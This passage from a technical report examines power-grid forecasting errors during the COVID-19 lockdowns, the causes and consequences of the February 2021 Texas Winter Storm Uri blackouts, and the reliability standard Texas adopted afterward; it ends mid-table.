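The forecasts that US operators used lost much less accuracy than the New York City models. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations* that the average day-ahead error on seven grids was 3.1 percent in April 2020, compared with 2.6 percent a year earlier. MISO's error rose from 1.3 to 3.0 percent, and California's reached 6.0 percent in May, but New York's was lower than in 2019. The New York comparison may understate the pandemic's effect, since Agdas and Barooah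 (2020) found in *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* that 2019 had been an unusually bad year for forecasts and that New York's errors did rise after the pandemic began. In northern Italy, where demand fell much further, the operator's average error was about four times its normal size.

### How a temporary drop can spoil next year's forecast

Adapting quickly can cause errors when the change is temporary. Zimmermann and Ziel found this in their forecasts of French and German load up to a year ahead. Their model keeps a running estimate of the level of load, after allowing for weather, season and holidays. Each week it adjusts that level by a fraction of the latest error, on average about 0.33 for France. It then assumes the level will stay the same throughout the coming year.

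The first French lockdown lasted nearly eight weeks. In that time the level would absorb about

1 − 0.67⁸ = 96 percent

of the drop, which Zimmermann and Ziel put at 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany. As a rough calculation, a forecast made at the end of the French lockdown would therefore be about 5.4 GW too low for much of the following year. French load in fact returned almost to its earlier level soon after the restrictions ended.

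Across all their test forecasts for France, the average error was 3.76 GW with the changing level and 3.53 GW without it. For Germany, the changing level still helped overall. When they gave the model the dates of the lockdowns, the errors fell from 3.76 to 3.60 GW in France and from 2.32 to 2.29 GW in Germany, but nobody could have known those dates a year ahead.

Knowing the lockdown dates would not have been enough to forecast demand, because the lockdowns differed. France locked down again in November 2020 under looser rules, and weather-corrected demand was only 2.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to RTE (2021). Some of that drop was left over from the spring. For 2020 as a whole, RTE (2021) reported a fall of 3.5 percent.

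### Why the lights stayed on

In spring 2020, load was below the forecast, so operators had scheduled more power than they needed. This wasted money but did not leave customers without electricity.

In the ten-unit example, LOLE rises twelvefold when every peak is 10 percent higher and falls by 94 percent when every peak is 10 percent lower. An adequacy target limits only the risk of having too little power, but the lockdown errors came from overestimating demand.

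Supply also remained reliable, at least at first. Ruan, Wu and colleagues found no consistent change in plant breakdowns on the two US grids with data. Breakdowns in PJM were about as common as in earlier years or slightly less so. In MISO, they were more frequent than usual in March but had become less frequent by June.

In France the lockdown did reduce supply, but with a delay. It disrupted maintenance at nuclear plants, which lowered their planned availability for the summer by an average of 13,300 MW, according to RTE's *L’équilibre offre-demande d’électricité pour l’été 2020* (2020). The owner kept another 2,500 MW offline to save fuel for the winter. RTE expected about 7,500 MW of spare capacity in normal summer weather, down from 20,000 MW the year before and the lowest in more than ten years.

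RTE did not know how fast the economy would recover, so for this study it assumed that demand would return to normal at once. Any slower recovery would only make a shortage less likely. Carrying the spring's low demand forward, as the year-ahead model did, would have hidden part of the risk. RTE concluded that France could get through the summer with imports, even if a heat wave coincided with a drought, and that the coming winter was the greater concern.

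### The troubles that low demand caused

Too little demand can also endanger a grid, but the danger is to operational security. RTE expected load to fall as low as 30,000 MW on summer nights and weekends. It might then have to export a surplus of up to 6,000 MW, well within the capacity of its lines to other countries. High voltage on lightly loaded lines was harder to manage, because many of the nuclear plants that normally help hold it down were out of service, especially in the north-west. RTE planned to switch off some lines, use equipment that absorbs reactive power, and call on wind and solar plants to help control the voltage.

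Great Britain's operator, then called National Grid ESO, had a further problem. Demand on the spring public holidays was about 20 percent lower than the year before, as Weltevreden, in *Managing reduced demand for electricity*, reported. Nuclear and renewable plants met nearly all of what remained, so few conventional generators were running, and the grid had less spinning mass to slow a change in frequency. Just after a plant fails,

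fall in frequency per second = (normal frequency × lost power) ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines).

Britain's grid normally runs at 50 Hz. If a 1,000 MW plant fails while the grid's spinning machines store 100,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, frequency starts to fall by 0.25 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, it falls twice as fast. Older relays disconnect small generators when frequency changes too quickly, so the failure of one large plant could have caused many small generators to disconnect.

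Versmissen, Dodd and Semenyuk (2021), consultants whom the operator hired to review its spending, describe what it did:

- It created a service that paid small wind and solar farms to reduce their output, and some customers to use more. By May 2020, 170 small generators had signed up, with 2,400 MW between them.
- It paid the Sizewell nuclear plant, the largest single unit on the grid, to run at reduced output, and extended the contract twice.
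- It lowered the output of three other large power stations almost daily, so that losing one of them would have less effect.
- On windy days with low demand, it paid conventional generators to run so that their spinning mass would steady the frequency.

The operator used the new service in late May. On the Sunday of a holiday weekend, demand on the high-voltage grid fell to a record low of 14.5 GW with 792 MW of the service in use, according to New Power's *Late May Bank holiday set new record for low demand*. The service reduces output from small local generators, so the high-voltage grid has to supply more. Without it, demand would have been about 13.7 GW.

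These measures kept the grid stable, but they were expensive. The cost of guarding against rapid changes in frequency rose from £139 million in 2019 to £279 million in 2020, partly because of windy weather. Versmissen and colleagues judged the spending reasonable and concluded that, on several days, the operator would probably have had to issue emergency instructions without the new service. The service ran again in the summer of 2021 and has since ended, according to NESO's *Optional Downward Flexibility Management (ODFM) Market Information*.

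### When adaptation is enough

An adaptive model needs measurements from the new conditions, which aren't available when those conditions begin. The French forecasters could borrow a week of data from Italy, but Italian forecasters had no such example to use. Wang and Wang point out that mobility data have the same limitation, because a model can't use a sudden fall in mobility until it has data on how that fall affects load.

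The change also has to be slow compared with the updating. If load drifts by *c* megawatts a day in one direction, and the model corrects a fraction *K* of each error, the error settles at

*c* ÷ *K*.

If load drifts by 100 MW a day, a forecast with a gain of 27 percent settles about 370 MW behind the actual load, while with a gain of 1 percent the error grows towards 10,000 MW. The lockdown lasted for weeks, which gave the French models time to recover most of their accuracy. A cold spell may last only four days, and after four daily corrections at a gain of 27 percent, 28 percent of the original error remains.

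Finally, the grid has to keep running despite forecast errors until the model adapts. The French grid could tolerate forecasts that were about 5 percent too high for several weeks because operators could turn plants down or export the surplus. Forecasts that are too low, as they were in Texas in February 2021, can be harder to tolerate. If load is 5 percent above the forecast and reserves are already low, operators may have to cut customers off that same evening, long before the model has enough new data to correct itself.

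## Winter Storm Uri in Texas, February 2021

In mid-February 2021, severe cold spread across all of Texas, and ERCOT cut off up to 20,000 MW of load to keep the grid from collapsing. A month earlier, ERCOT's consultants had finished a study of how often Texas would run short of power, in which the average simulated shortage was 1,541 MW.

### What the January study had calculated

Texas had no binding standard and relied instead on the theory that high prices during shortages would lead investors to build enough plants. In *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins*, Carden and Dombrowsky (2021) projected that by 2024 investors would stop building at a reserve margin of 12.25 percent. That margin gave an LOLE of 0.5 days a year, five times the usual North American limit of one day in ten years. Meeting the limit would have required a margin of 15.75 percent.

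Carden and Dombrowsky ran a Monte Carlo study, like PJM's. They combined 40 weather years (1980 to 2019) with five levels of load forecast error and 50 random draws of plant breakdowns to make 10,000 simulated years. The average simulated shortage lasted 2.9 hours and left customers without about 4,500 MWh. Texans lost that much energy every 14 minutes during Uri when ERCOT was cutting 20,000 MW.

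The 40 weather years included several severe freezes, so simulated demand could rise in the cold, but the simulated plants were no more likely to break down in cold weather. Carden and Dombrowsky took each unit's typical time between breakdowns and time to repair mainly from records for 2018 and 2019, and their appendix on outages describes no link to temperature. They explain in a footnote that they did not model "common mode failures related to winter weather extremes" or problems with gas delivery, because the study was about having enough plants for the summer peak.

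Other parts of the study were also designed around summer. The reserve margin compared summer demand with mostly summer plant ratings. Carden and Dombrowsky checked the simulated breakdowns against real ones on the three days with the highest load in 2018, all in July. The model had 3,000 to 3,400 MW out of service on those days, compared with 1,900 to 2,300 MW in reality, so it appeared conservative. In a companion document, Carden and Dombrowsky answered twenty questions and comments about prices, batteries, renewables and breakdown rates, none of which concerned winter.

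A rough calculation shows how unlikely Uri was under these assumptions. Treat the study's 68,395 MW of conventional plants as 342 units of 200 MW, each with the fleet's average forced outage rate of 5.9 percent. If they fail independently, about 20 units are out at any time, or 4,000 MW, with a standard deviation of

200 × √(342 × 0.059 × 0.941) = 870 MW.

On the morning of 16 February 2021, breakdowns had taken out about 26,300 MW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity, more than 25 standard deviations above that average. If the units were twice as large, the figure would still be 18 standard deviations above it. Such a morning would not occur in ten thousand simulated years, or even in ten million.

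### The winter that ERCOT had prepared for

ERCOT assessed winter separately, in a seasonal report published on 5 November 2020 that gave scenarios without probabilities. In the main scenario, demand peaked at 57,699 MW and ERCOT had about 16,200 MW to spare. NERC's winter report, which counted capacity slightly differently, gave ERCOT a reserve margin of 49.8 percent.

In the most extreme scenario, demand reached 67,208 MW while many plants were out of service, leaving only 1,352 MW in reserve. That was below the 2,300 MW at which ERCOT then expected to declare an emergency, but supply still met all demand. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) compares this scenario with conditions at 9 a.m. on 16 February, when the gap between supply and demand was widest. Some figures below are rounded.

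| | Most extreme scenario (MW) | 16 February, 9 a.m. (MW) | Contribution to the difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected resources | 82,513 | 82,513 | 0 |
| Wind output below expectation | 0 | 2,830 | 2,800 |
| Thermal plants in maintenance | 4,074 | 4,930 | 900 |
| Thermal plants forced out | 9,879 | 26,280 | 16,400 |
| Demand | 67,208 | 76,819 | 9,600 |
| **Left over** | **1,352** | **−28,345** | **29,700** |

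Breakdowns at thermal plants account for 55 percent of the difference, higher demand for about a third, and low wind output for about a tenth. The wind shortfall that morning was well within what ERCOT had considered, because it had a separate scenario with 5,279 MW less wind power than expected.

The 76,819 MW peak is ERCOT's estimate of what demand would have been had it not cut customers off. Once the cuts began, meters recorded only the load that was still connected. The date of the peak is also uncertain. King and colleagues place it on 16 February, while FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives the same figure for 15 February.

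But demand clearly exceeded the extreme scenario. At 8 p.m. on 14 February, before any load shedding, metered load reached 69,871 MW, about 2,700 MW above the scenario. Even if ERCOT's estimate for 16 February was 5,000 MW too high, the shortfall was still more than 23,000 MW. Thermal breakdowns would then account for two thirds of the difference instead of 55 percent.

The shortfall was larger than the 20,000 MW that ERCOT ordered utilities to cut, because customers were also using less electricity for other reasons. Industrial customers that ERCOT paid to be on standby reduced their use by more than 1,400 MW. Many businesses had closed for the storm, and some customers were using less to avoid high prices. King and colleagues could not separate these effects.

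### The forecast for Monday morning

On 28 January, ERCOT's meteorologist began warning colleagues about a possible severe freeze. The load and the exact timing and depth of the cold remained hard to predict.

On 8 February, ERCOT forecast a load of 58,728 MW for 8 a.m. on Monday, 15 February. It later estimated that demand would have been 75,573 MW without load shedding, so the forecast was 16,845 MW too low, or 22 percent. By the morning of 14 February, the forecast for the same hour was only 3,540 MW too low, or 5 percent.

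Much of the improvement came from the weather forecast. On 8 February, ERCOT's forecast low for the Dallas area in the coming week was −6 °C (20.5 °F). Four days later, it was −17.5 °C (0.5 °F). Over the same four days, the forecast low for the San Antonio and Austin area dropped from −3 °C to −13 °C. The load forecasts were least accurate late at night and early in the morning.

The weather forecasts may not explain the whole error. Winter load in Texas had never exceeded about 66,000 MW, so forecasters had to extrapolate beyond their data. King and colleagues attribute the error "at least partially" to the weather forecasts and do not say how much had other causes. The last 3,540 MW exceeded the 2,300 MW of reserves at which ERCOT declared its first alert.

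A perfect load forecast on 8 February would have helped less than the size of the error suggests, because new power plants cannot be built in a week. ERCOT asked plant owners that day to consider postponing maintenance, and by the evening of 14 February they had returned about 1,700 MW to service. Federal and state regulators let some plants exceed their pollution limits, which allowed up to 1,400 MW more. Together these measures came to about a tenth of the shortfall on 16 February.

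### Why so many plants failed together

Between noon on 14 February and noon on 15 February, the thermal capacity out of service rose from 13,700 to 31,100 MW. Plant owners reported the causes of their outages to ERCOT. The table gives the most capacity that was out of service at any one time during the storm for each cause. These peaks came at different times, and some units appear under several causes, so the rows can't be added up.

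| Reported cause | Peak capacity out (MW) | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, such as frozen pipes or ice on turbine blades | 30,000 | 167 |
| Lack of fuel | 6,700 | 131 |
| Equipment faults | 5,600 | 146 |
| Loss of a power line or substation | 1,900 | 18 |
| Abnormal frequency | 1,800 | 8 |

These figures use the maximum rated output of each unit, which overstates the loss from wind farms, since they rarely run at full power.

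In thermal plants, water froze in intakes, valves and sensing lines, the narrow tubes that connect instruments to the equipment they monitor. A frozen sensing line may shut down a plant even though its turbine is sound. The cold also contributed to faults that owners did not report as weather-related. FERC and NERC found that mechanical and electrical failures across Texas and the neighbouring states that the storm hit became more common as temperatures dropped.

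In the same region, 81 percent of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum that the generating unit was supposedly designed for. Owners often hadn't allowed for wind, which cools equipment faster, and many didn't know their plant's design temperature. A planner who relied on the owners' figures would have underestimated breakdowns, even in a forecast that linked them to temperature.

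Gas-fired power plants also depended on a supply system that was freezing. Gas from a well contains water, which can form ice and block the pipes. Texas gas production fell from 21.3 billion cubic feet a day in the week before the worst cold to 11.8 billion on 17 February. King and colleagues had data on 27 processing plants in the Permian Basin, the state's main gas region, and 18 of them produced nothing that day. Homes also needed more gas for heating, and some power plants had contracts that let suppliers interrupt their deliveries. Power plants with firm contracts reported shortages as well.

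Gas shortages began before the power cuts. ERCOT received notices of restricted gas supply on 9 February, and some power plants were already running short the next day. The cuts then worsened the shortages, because many gas processing plants and compressors run on grid electricity. When the storm began, Oncor, a large Texas utility, had 35 gas sites on its list of places to keep connected, and it had added 168 more by the end. King and colleagues also found that 67 sites in the fuel supply chain for power plants had enrolled in an ERCOT programme that paid them to stop using power in an emergency.

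This created a feedback loop. Suppose that for every 100 MW of load shed, gas equipment loses power that would have kept 10 MW of generation running. A shortage of 10,000 MW then requires another 1,000 MW of cuts, which require another 100 MW, and so on, for a total of

10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 11,100 MW.

The 10 percent is invented. King and colleagues lacked the data to measure how large the effect was during Uri.

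### Close to collapse

ERCOT declared the first emergency level at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February, the second at 1:07 and the third at 1:20, when it ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding. Generators kept failing faster than utilities could cut load. ERCOT raised the total to 2,000 MW, then 5,000, 8,500 and 10,500 MW.

Frequency reached its lowest point, 59.302 Hz, at about 1:55 a.m. It was below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds in total. ERCOT's rules allow generators to disconnect after nine minutes at that level. FERC and NERC estimate that about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected had the frequency stayed there that long, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid.

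The automatic relays that disconnect customers helped little because they start to act at 59.3 Hz, just below the lowest frequency that night. For more than four minutes, frequency was low enough to bring generators closer to disconnecting but slightly too high to trigger most of the relays. A few dozen circuits did trip because of small differences in the equipment, cutting about 200 MW. Operators had to make the remaining cuts by ordering utilities to disconnect customers.

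The nine-minute rule may also have made the grid look safer than it was. Eight units totaling 1,800 MW, most of them coal-fired, shut down, and their operators gave frequency as the reason, although relays set according to the rules should not have disconnected them. At some plants, equipment responding to the frequency changes caused swings in boiler or exhaust pressure, which triggered other safety systems.

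Restarting a collapsed grid would also have been harder than usual, because several of the generators that can start without outside power had failed. At least six had equipment faults and at least five had fuel problems, though some may have had both.

### Three days of power cuts

By 7 p.m. on 15 February, the cuts had reached 20,000 MW, about a quarter of estimated demand. Load shedding lasted more than 70 hours, and ERCOT returned to normal operations on the morning of 19 February. FERC and NERC call these cuts, together with smaller ones in neighbouring regions, the largest controlled load shedding in US history.

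FERC and NERC report that more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for up to four days. King and colleagues report that about 4.5 million customer meters lost power, which would mean considerably more people, since most households have more than one member.

Utilities had planned to rotate outages, but only for much smaller cuts. They tried to keep power on for circuits with hospitals and other critical customers, and they had to leave a quarter of the load on circuits with automatic relays in case frequency fell again. That left too few other circuits to rotate the outages among, so many neighbourhoods had no power for days.

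FERC and NERC cite at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm, and of medical conditions that the cold made worse. The state health department later counted 246. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths in Texas with the number expected for the time of year and estimated about 700, with a range of 426 to 978. An official count can miss deaths from causes such as heart disease if nobody records that the cold contributed. Estimates of excess deaths depend on how many deaths would have been normal during a pandemic.

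More than 14 million people had to boil their water because pipes had burst and water systems had lost power. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion. Even if ERCOT had cut the full 20,000 MW for all 70 hours, customers would have gone without 1.4 million MWh, so the damage was at least about $57,000 per MWh. The January study had valued lost load at $9,000 per MWh. A value that is reasonable for a three-hour shortage in summer can be far too low for three days without heating.

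The January study also put average unserved energy at 2,171 MWh a year. If the cuts during Uri averaged only half their peak, the unserved energy over three days was more than 300 times that annual average.

The state commission kept the wholesale price at its maximum of $9,000 per MWh to encourage plants to run and customers to use less. High prices were meant to prevent shortages, but they could not end this one because the owners of frozen plants could not respond to them. According to press reports cited by King and colleagues, the state's four largest power producers together lost between $2.5 billion and $4 billion, partly because their plants had failed and partly because gas was expensive. The risk of such losses gave them a strong financial reason to prepare for such a storm, if they had expected one.

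Neighbouring grids faced the same cold but could import more power than Texas. Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator to the north, averaged 20,000 MW out of service for more than four days. MISO also lost many plants in its southern region. It could import almost 13,000 MW from regions farther east with milder weather, and it passed some of that power on to Southwest Power Pool, while Texas could import little more than 1,000 MW. Southwest Power Pool's load cuts peaked at 2,718 MW and lasted just over four hours in total.

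### The freezes of 1989 and 2011

Texas had twice before cut off customers in a freeze, and King and colleagues compare the three events. The outage figures include planned maintenance.

| | December 1989 | February 2011 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand without cuts (MW) | about 39,700 | 59,000 | 76,819 |
| Largest cut (MW) | 1,710 | 4,000 to 4,900 | 20,000 |
| Capacity out of service (MW) | about 13,000, not necessarily all at once | about 27,200 | 52,037 |
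| Units with problems | 86 | 193 to 225 | about 585 |
| Lowest frequency (Hz) | 59.65 | 59.58 | 59.30 |
| Length of load shedding | under 10 hours | about 7 hours | more than 70 hours |

ERCOT's own list gives 500 MW for 1989, while the larger figure comes from the state commission's review.

The 1989 freeze was about as cold as Uri. Austin had the same low in both, Dallas was half a degree Celsius colder in 2021, and Houston was about 3 °C colder in 1989. Months before the 1989 freeze, the commission's staff had warned that severe winter weather could interrupt the gas supply to power plants. That December, gas suppliers cut deliveries to utilities, and instruments and valves froze at the plants. Utilities expected their repairs and improvements to cost less than $3 million.

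The weather in 2011 was milder, but breakdowns took 14,702 MW offline at the worst point. Federal and regional investigators recommended that owners insulate and heat exposed equipment, find out what temperatures their plants could withstand, and design new ones for the lowest temperature ever recorded nearby. They also told utilities to check which gas facilities they needed to keep connected. The Texas legislature ordered a report on how well plants had prepared for extreme weather. The commission published one in 2012 but no others before Uri, and King and colleagues could not establish whether owners had followed its advice.

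ERCOT and Texas RE inspected 75 to 80 power plant units in a typical year, although the pandemic forced them to do it remotely before the winter of 2020–21. Inspectors could see whether a plant was carrying out its winter plan, but found it hard to judge whether the plan was any good unless the plant had frozen before. In the cold spells before 2021, all less severe than Uri, fewer plants lost output to frozen instruments, which seemed to show that the inspections were working.

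FERC and NERC found that 26 generating units in ERCOT, with a combined capacity of 3,675 MW, had no winter plan. Of the roughly 585 units that had problems in 2021, 96 had also had problems in 2011, and eight had failed in all three freezes.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Uri was worse in some respects than any earlier event in the Texas record. Breakdowns at thermal plants had never come close to 26,000 MW, and demand had almost doubled since 1989, so similar cold put a much larger load on the grid. A planner who assumed a repeat of an earlier disaster would have underestimated Uri.

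But even the 2011 disaster was worse than ERCOT's most extreme scenario, which assumed 9,879 MW of thermal breakdowns. That was a third less than the total breakdowns of 2011, and the grid had grown since. ERCOT had based its normal outage figures on winters since 2017, which left out 2011. With the 2011 figure, the scenario would have shown a shortfall of about 3,500 MW instead of 1,352 MW to spare.

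ERCOT also never combined its worst assumptions. Some of its scenarios had extreme demand and many breakdowns, and another had little wind, but none had all three. FERC and NERC calculate that the combination would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW. Adding the breakdowns of 2011 would have raised the deficit to about 8,700 MW. This figure is rough because a few of the units that failed in 2011 were wind farms, but it is almost a third of the shortfall during Uri. A deficit of that size would have meant load shedding on a scale that Texas had never seen.

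Combining bad assumptions can look excessive if a planner treats them as independent. ERCOT's extreme demand was a level that it expected to exceed in one winter out of ten, and its extreme breakdowns were at the 95th percentile. Taking both as chances per winter, the chance of exceeding both would be

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent,

or once in 200 winters, if they were unrelated. If the same cold caused both, the chance could be as high as 5 percent, or once in 20 winters.

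Planners had been advised to look for such combinations. After a freeze in 2014, NERC recommended that winter assessments include the loss of varying amounts of gas-fired generation. After another freeze in 2018, federal and regional investigators recommended more extreme scenarios that removed plants known to fail in the cold. ERCOT partly followed this advice, but its scenarios did not include a gas shortage that disabled many plants at once.

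So this kind of disaster was foreseeable, and anyone reading the record could easily have expected a power cut of 5,000 or 10,000 MW. It is harder to argue that anyone should have predicted 20,000 MW for three days. But several useful precautions did not depend on knowing the size of the cut. For example, a utility could have found out which gas compressors were on its circuits, as investigators had recommended ten years earlier, without any forecast of the next freeze.

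## The standard Texas adopted after Uri, and the later winter storms

After Uri, Texas set a reliability standard for the whole grid and required owners to prepare their power plants for severe cold. Both changes came from Senate Bill 3, which the legislature passed in 2021.

### Preparing the plants

The state commission introduced its weatherization rule in stages. By 2022, according to Texas RE, owners had to prepare for winter and summer, and inspectors checked them in both seasons. If a plant had repeated or major weather-related outages, an independent engineer had to assess it. The commission added wind chill requirements in 2023, after Uri had shown that many owners' design temperatures did not account for wind.

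ERCOT (2025) counted 4,079 inspections of generation and transmission equipment from December 2021 to late 2025, or about 1,000 a year. Before Uri, inspectors checked 75 to 80 power plant units in a typical year.

Federal rules took longer. NERC proposed a mandatory winterization standard in 2012, after the 2011 freeze, but the industry settled for a voluntary guideline. The mandatory standard that followed Uri, EOP-012, defines an extreme cold temperature for each plant. Only 0.2 percent of the hours in December, January and February since 2000 have been colder, which is about four hours per winter, or 108 hours over 25 winters. But the coldest hours cluster, and one storm as long as Uri could account for more than half of them. A plant can therefore be built to run at its extreme cold temperature and still freeze for much of such a storm, when its power is needed most.

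### Three limits instead of one

On 9 September 2024 the commission adopted the grid-wide standard, 16 TAC 25.508. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* sets three limits:

| What it limits | Limit | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of shortages | 0.1 a year on average | None |
| Length of a shortage | Under 12 hours | 1% of simulations may exceed it |
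| Load shed in any hour | Less than utilities can safely rotate among customers | 1% of simulations may exceed it |

The first is the usual North American limit. *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy* (Warnken, 2024) gives ERCOT's reasons for adding the other two. An average frequency does not show how bad the worst shortages are. The limit on size reflects a physical constraint, because in a large enough shortage utilities run out of circuits to rotate and some neighbourhoods stay dark, as they did during Uri. The limit on length is a policy choice about how long customers should have to go without power. ERCOT did not propose a limit on expected unserved energy, because that is also an average, but the rule requires ERCOT to report it.

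The rule calls the first limit a loss-of-load expectation, but its wording refers to shortages rather than days with a shortage. ERCOT's public explainer, *Reliability Standard* (2026), defines a shortage as one or more consecutive hours in which supply can't meet demand. By that definition, Uri was a single shortage, although it lasted about three days. The limit on length compensates by treating a three-day shortage differently from a one-hour one.

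### What the 1 percent tolerance allows

A true maximum would be impractical because the worst simulated result usually gets worse as planners simulate more years. Some tolerance is therefore necessary, but ERCOT's descriptions of it differ by a factor of ten.

The rule defines the tolerance as a percentage of simulations. If each simulation covers one year, a 1 percent tolerance allows one shortage over the limit in 100 years, which is how Warnken also interprets it. The frequency limit allows ten shortages in that time, so one in ten of them could be too long or too large.

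During the rulemaking, ERCOT had used a different percentage. Hobbs (2023), in *PUC Project No. 54584, Reliability Standard for the ERCOT Market*, gave the commission the share of shortages that exceeded each limit. If shortages occur once in ten years, a limit exceeded in 1 percent of them is exceeded once in 1,000 years. ERCOT's public explanation omits the tolerance and presents both limits as maximums across all simulated outcomes.

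Hobbs, an ERCOT vice president, sent the commission the results for simulated grids with different shortage rates. The last column below converts her percentages into years.

| Average frequency of shortages | Share longer than 10 hours | Share larger than 10,000 MW | One larger than 10,000 MW every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 years | 4.90% | 6.86% | 73 years |
| 1 in 10 years | 1.66% | 2.78% | 360 years |
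| 1 in 15 years | 0.30% | 1.09% | 1,400 years |
| 1 in 20 years | 0.19% | 0.78% | 2,600 years |

Halving the frequency of shortages from one in 5 years to one in 10 made large shortages about five times as rare, because the plants that prevent small shortages also make the big ones smaller. With one shortage in 10 years, only 0.57 percent of shortages exceeded 14,000 MW, or about one every 1,750 years. In these simulations, a grid that met the frequency limit would easily meet the size limit too, so adding the size limit would change little. But the results depend on how many plants the model assumes will fail in severe cold.

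The tolerance also doesn't limit how far a shortage can exceed 12 hours or the rotation limit. A grid that had to cut off 20,000 MW for three days once every 100 years could meet all three limits if its other shortages were few and small. Hobbs told the commissioners that they would be accepting some rare shortages beyond whichever levels they chose.

### Compliance inside a model

Texas meets the standard "if an ERCOT probability-based model simulation demonstrates" that the grid stays within the limits. Compliance therefore depends on the simulation rather than on whether blackouts actually occur, which makes the choice of model very important. ERCOT must publish its assumptions, including the weather years, the plants it expects to open and close, and how well weatherization works. The public has at least 30 days to comment, and the commission reviews the final list. ERCOT must run the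 assessment at least once every three years, for the current year and for three years ahead.

If an assessment finds that the grid does not meet the standard, ERCOT must explain the deficiency, propose changes to the electricity market and estimate their cost. An independent market monitor reviews the proposals, and the commission decides whether any change is necessary. Failing the assessment does not automatically require anyone to build anything. One commenter on the first assessment objected that three years is too short to design a market change and wait for new plants to open.

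Cost could become a reason to do little. After a survey of customers, the commission valued lost load at $35,000 per MWh, almost four times the figure in the January 2021 study. In 2023 ERCOT put the cost of a new gas turbine at about $119,000 per megawatt per year. (Hobbs' letter has $119 per MW, evidently meaning per kW.) With the European cost formula, these figures justify

119,000 ÷ 35,000 = 3.4 hours of shortage a year.

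Even if every shortage allowed by the frequency limit lasted 12 hours, shortages would average only 1.2 hours a year. The Texas standard is therefore stricter than the formula would recommend, and the gap widens as turbines get more expensive. ERCOT is updating its cost estimate.

### Fitting generator failures to temperature

Researchers had worked out how to model plants that fail together before Uri. In *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events and quantifies temperature dependence*, Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019) used 23 years of records from 1,845 generators in PJM. In their model a generator is either working or broken, and each hour it has some probability of changing from one state to the other. Older models keep these probabilities constant. Murphy, Sowell and Apt let them vary with temperature and load, using logistic regression:

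ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + effect of temperature + effect of load,

where *p* is the probability that a working generator fails in the next hour. A second equation of the same form gives the probability of recovery.

Temperature had a statistically significant effect on every type of generator. The effect was strongest for gas and diesel units in the cold and for nuclear units in the heat. The model also predicted outages better than the usual assumption that generators fail independently and at a constant rate.

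Separate equations for failure and recovery show why the length of a cold spell matters. Suppose that normally 0.1 percent of working generators fail each hour and 2 percent of broken ones return to service. In the long run, 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or 4.8 percent, are out of service. If cold triples the failure rate and halves the recovery rate, the long-run figure rises to 23 percent, but only about 10 percent are out after one day and 16 percent after three. These rates are invented, but any model of this kind produces the same gradual build-up.

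In *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020) then found that using temperature-dependent outage rates raised the reserve margin PJM needed to meet the standard of one day in ten years from 15.9 to 22.9 percent. More than 95 percent of the risk fell in July. PJM also found that temperature matters, but its current method puts most of the risk in winter, partly because it includes the outages of December 2022.

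### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott struck the eastern half of the United States just before Christmas 2022. The cold arrived quickly and covered so many grids at once that few had power to spare for their neighbours.

FERC and NERC investigated the storm in *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation on the eastern grid was out because of unexpected failures. Including plants that were already out of service, 127,000 MW was unavailable, or 18 percent of the generation planners had counted on in the US part of that grid. Utilities in the Southeast deliberately cut more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, though not all at once. This was the largest deliberate power cut in the eastern grid's history and the first for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility.

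Demand forecasts were also too low. PJM had predicted a peak of about 127,000 MW for 23 December, but the actual peak was at least 8,000 MW higher, an error of about 6 percent. The next morning, PJM had about 46,000 MW of forced outages, nearly a quarter of its capacity, and it narrowly avoided cutting off customers. ERCOT did not shed load either, although demand in Texas also exceeded its forecast.

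FERC and NERC attributed 41 percent of the failures to mechanical and electrical problems, 31 percent to freezing and 24 percent to fuel. As in Uri, mechanical and electrical failures became more common as temperatures fell, and most of the units that froze did so above their documented minimum temperature. These failures occurred nearly two years after Uri and across a much larger region, so the problem was not limited to Texas. FERC and NERC recommended completing the mandatory cold-weather standards, checking that owners followed them, and setting reliability rules for the gas supply.

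PJM draws whole days of past outages, which preserves the effect of whatever made the plants fail together, even if nobody understands the cause. But this method relies on only seven very cold days. ERCOT instead uses a fitted curve, which can estimate outages at temperatures between or beyond those of past storms, though the estimates may be wrong.

### Cold weather in the Texas model

ERCOT's model draws ordinary breakdowns at random from recent records, then adds weather-related breakdowns. In winter, the probability of a weather-related breakdown depends on the wind chill near the plant. Hobbs explains that ERCOT estimated these probabilities from four storms: the February 2011 freeze, Uri, Elliott, and the early 2023 ice storm Mara.

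At a given wind chill, chance adds little variation to the total capacity lost in the model. If the 342 units of 200 MW from the Uri calculation fail independently, each with a probability of 10 percent, the expected loss is about 6,800 MW, with a standard deviation of 1,100 MW. If the probability is 30 percent, the expected loss is 20,500 MW, with a standard deviation of 1,700 MW. An error in the curve relating wind chill to failure probability can therefore change the estimated loss far more than the random draws do.

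ERCOT then reduced modeled weather-related failures by 85 percent to account for the weatherization rule, except for failures caused only by a lack of fuel. In the ten-unit example, cold raised the outage rate from 5 to 20 percent on the one very cold day. The table shows how much the results depend on the share of that increase that weatherization prevents.

| Share of the increase prevented | Outage rate on the cold day | Chance of a shortage that day | LOLE for the year |
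|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12.1% | 0.22 |
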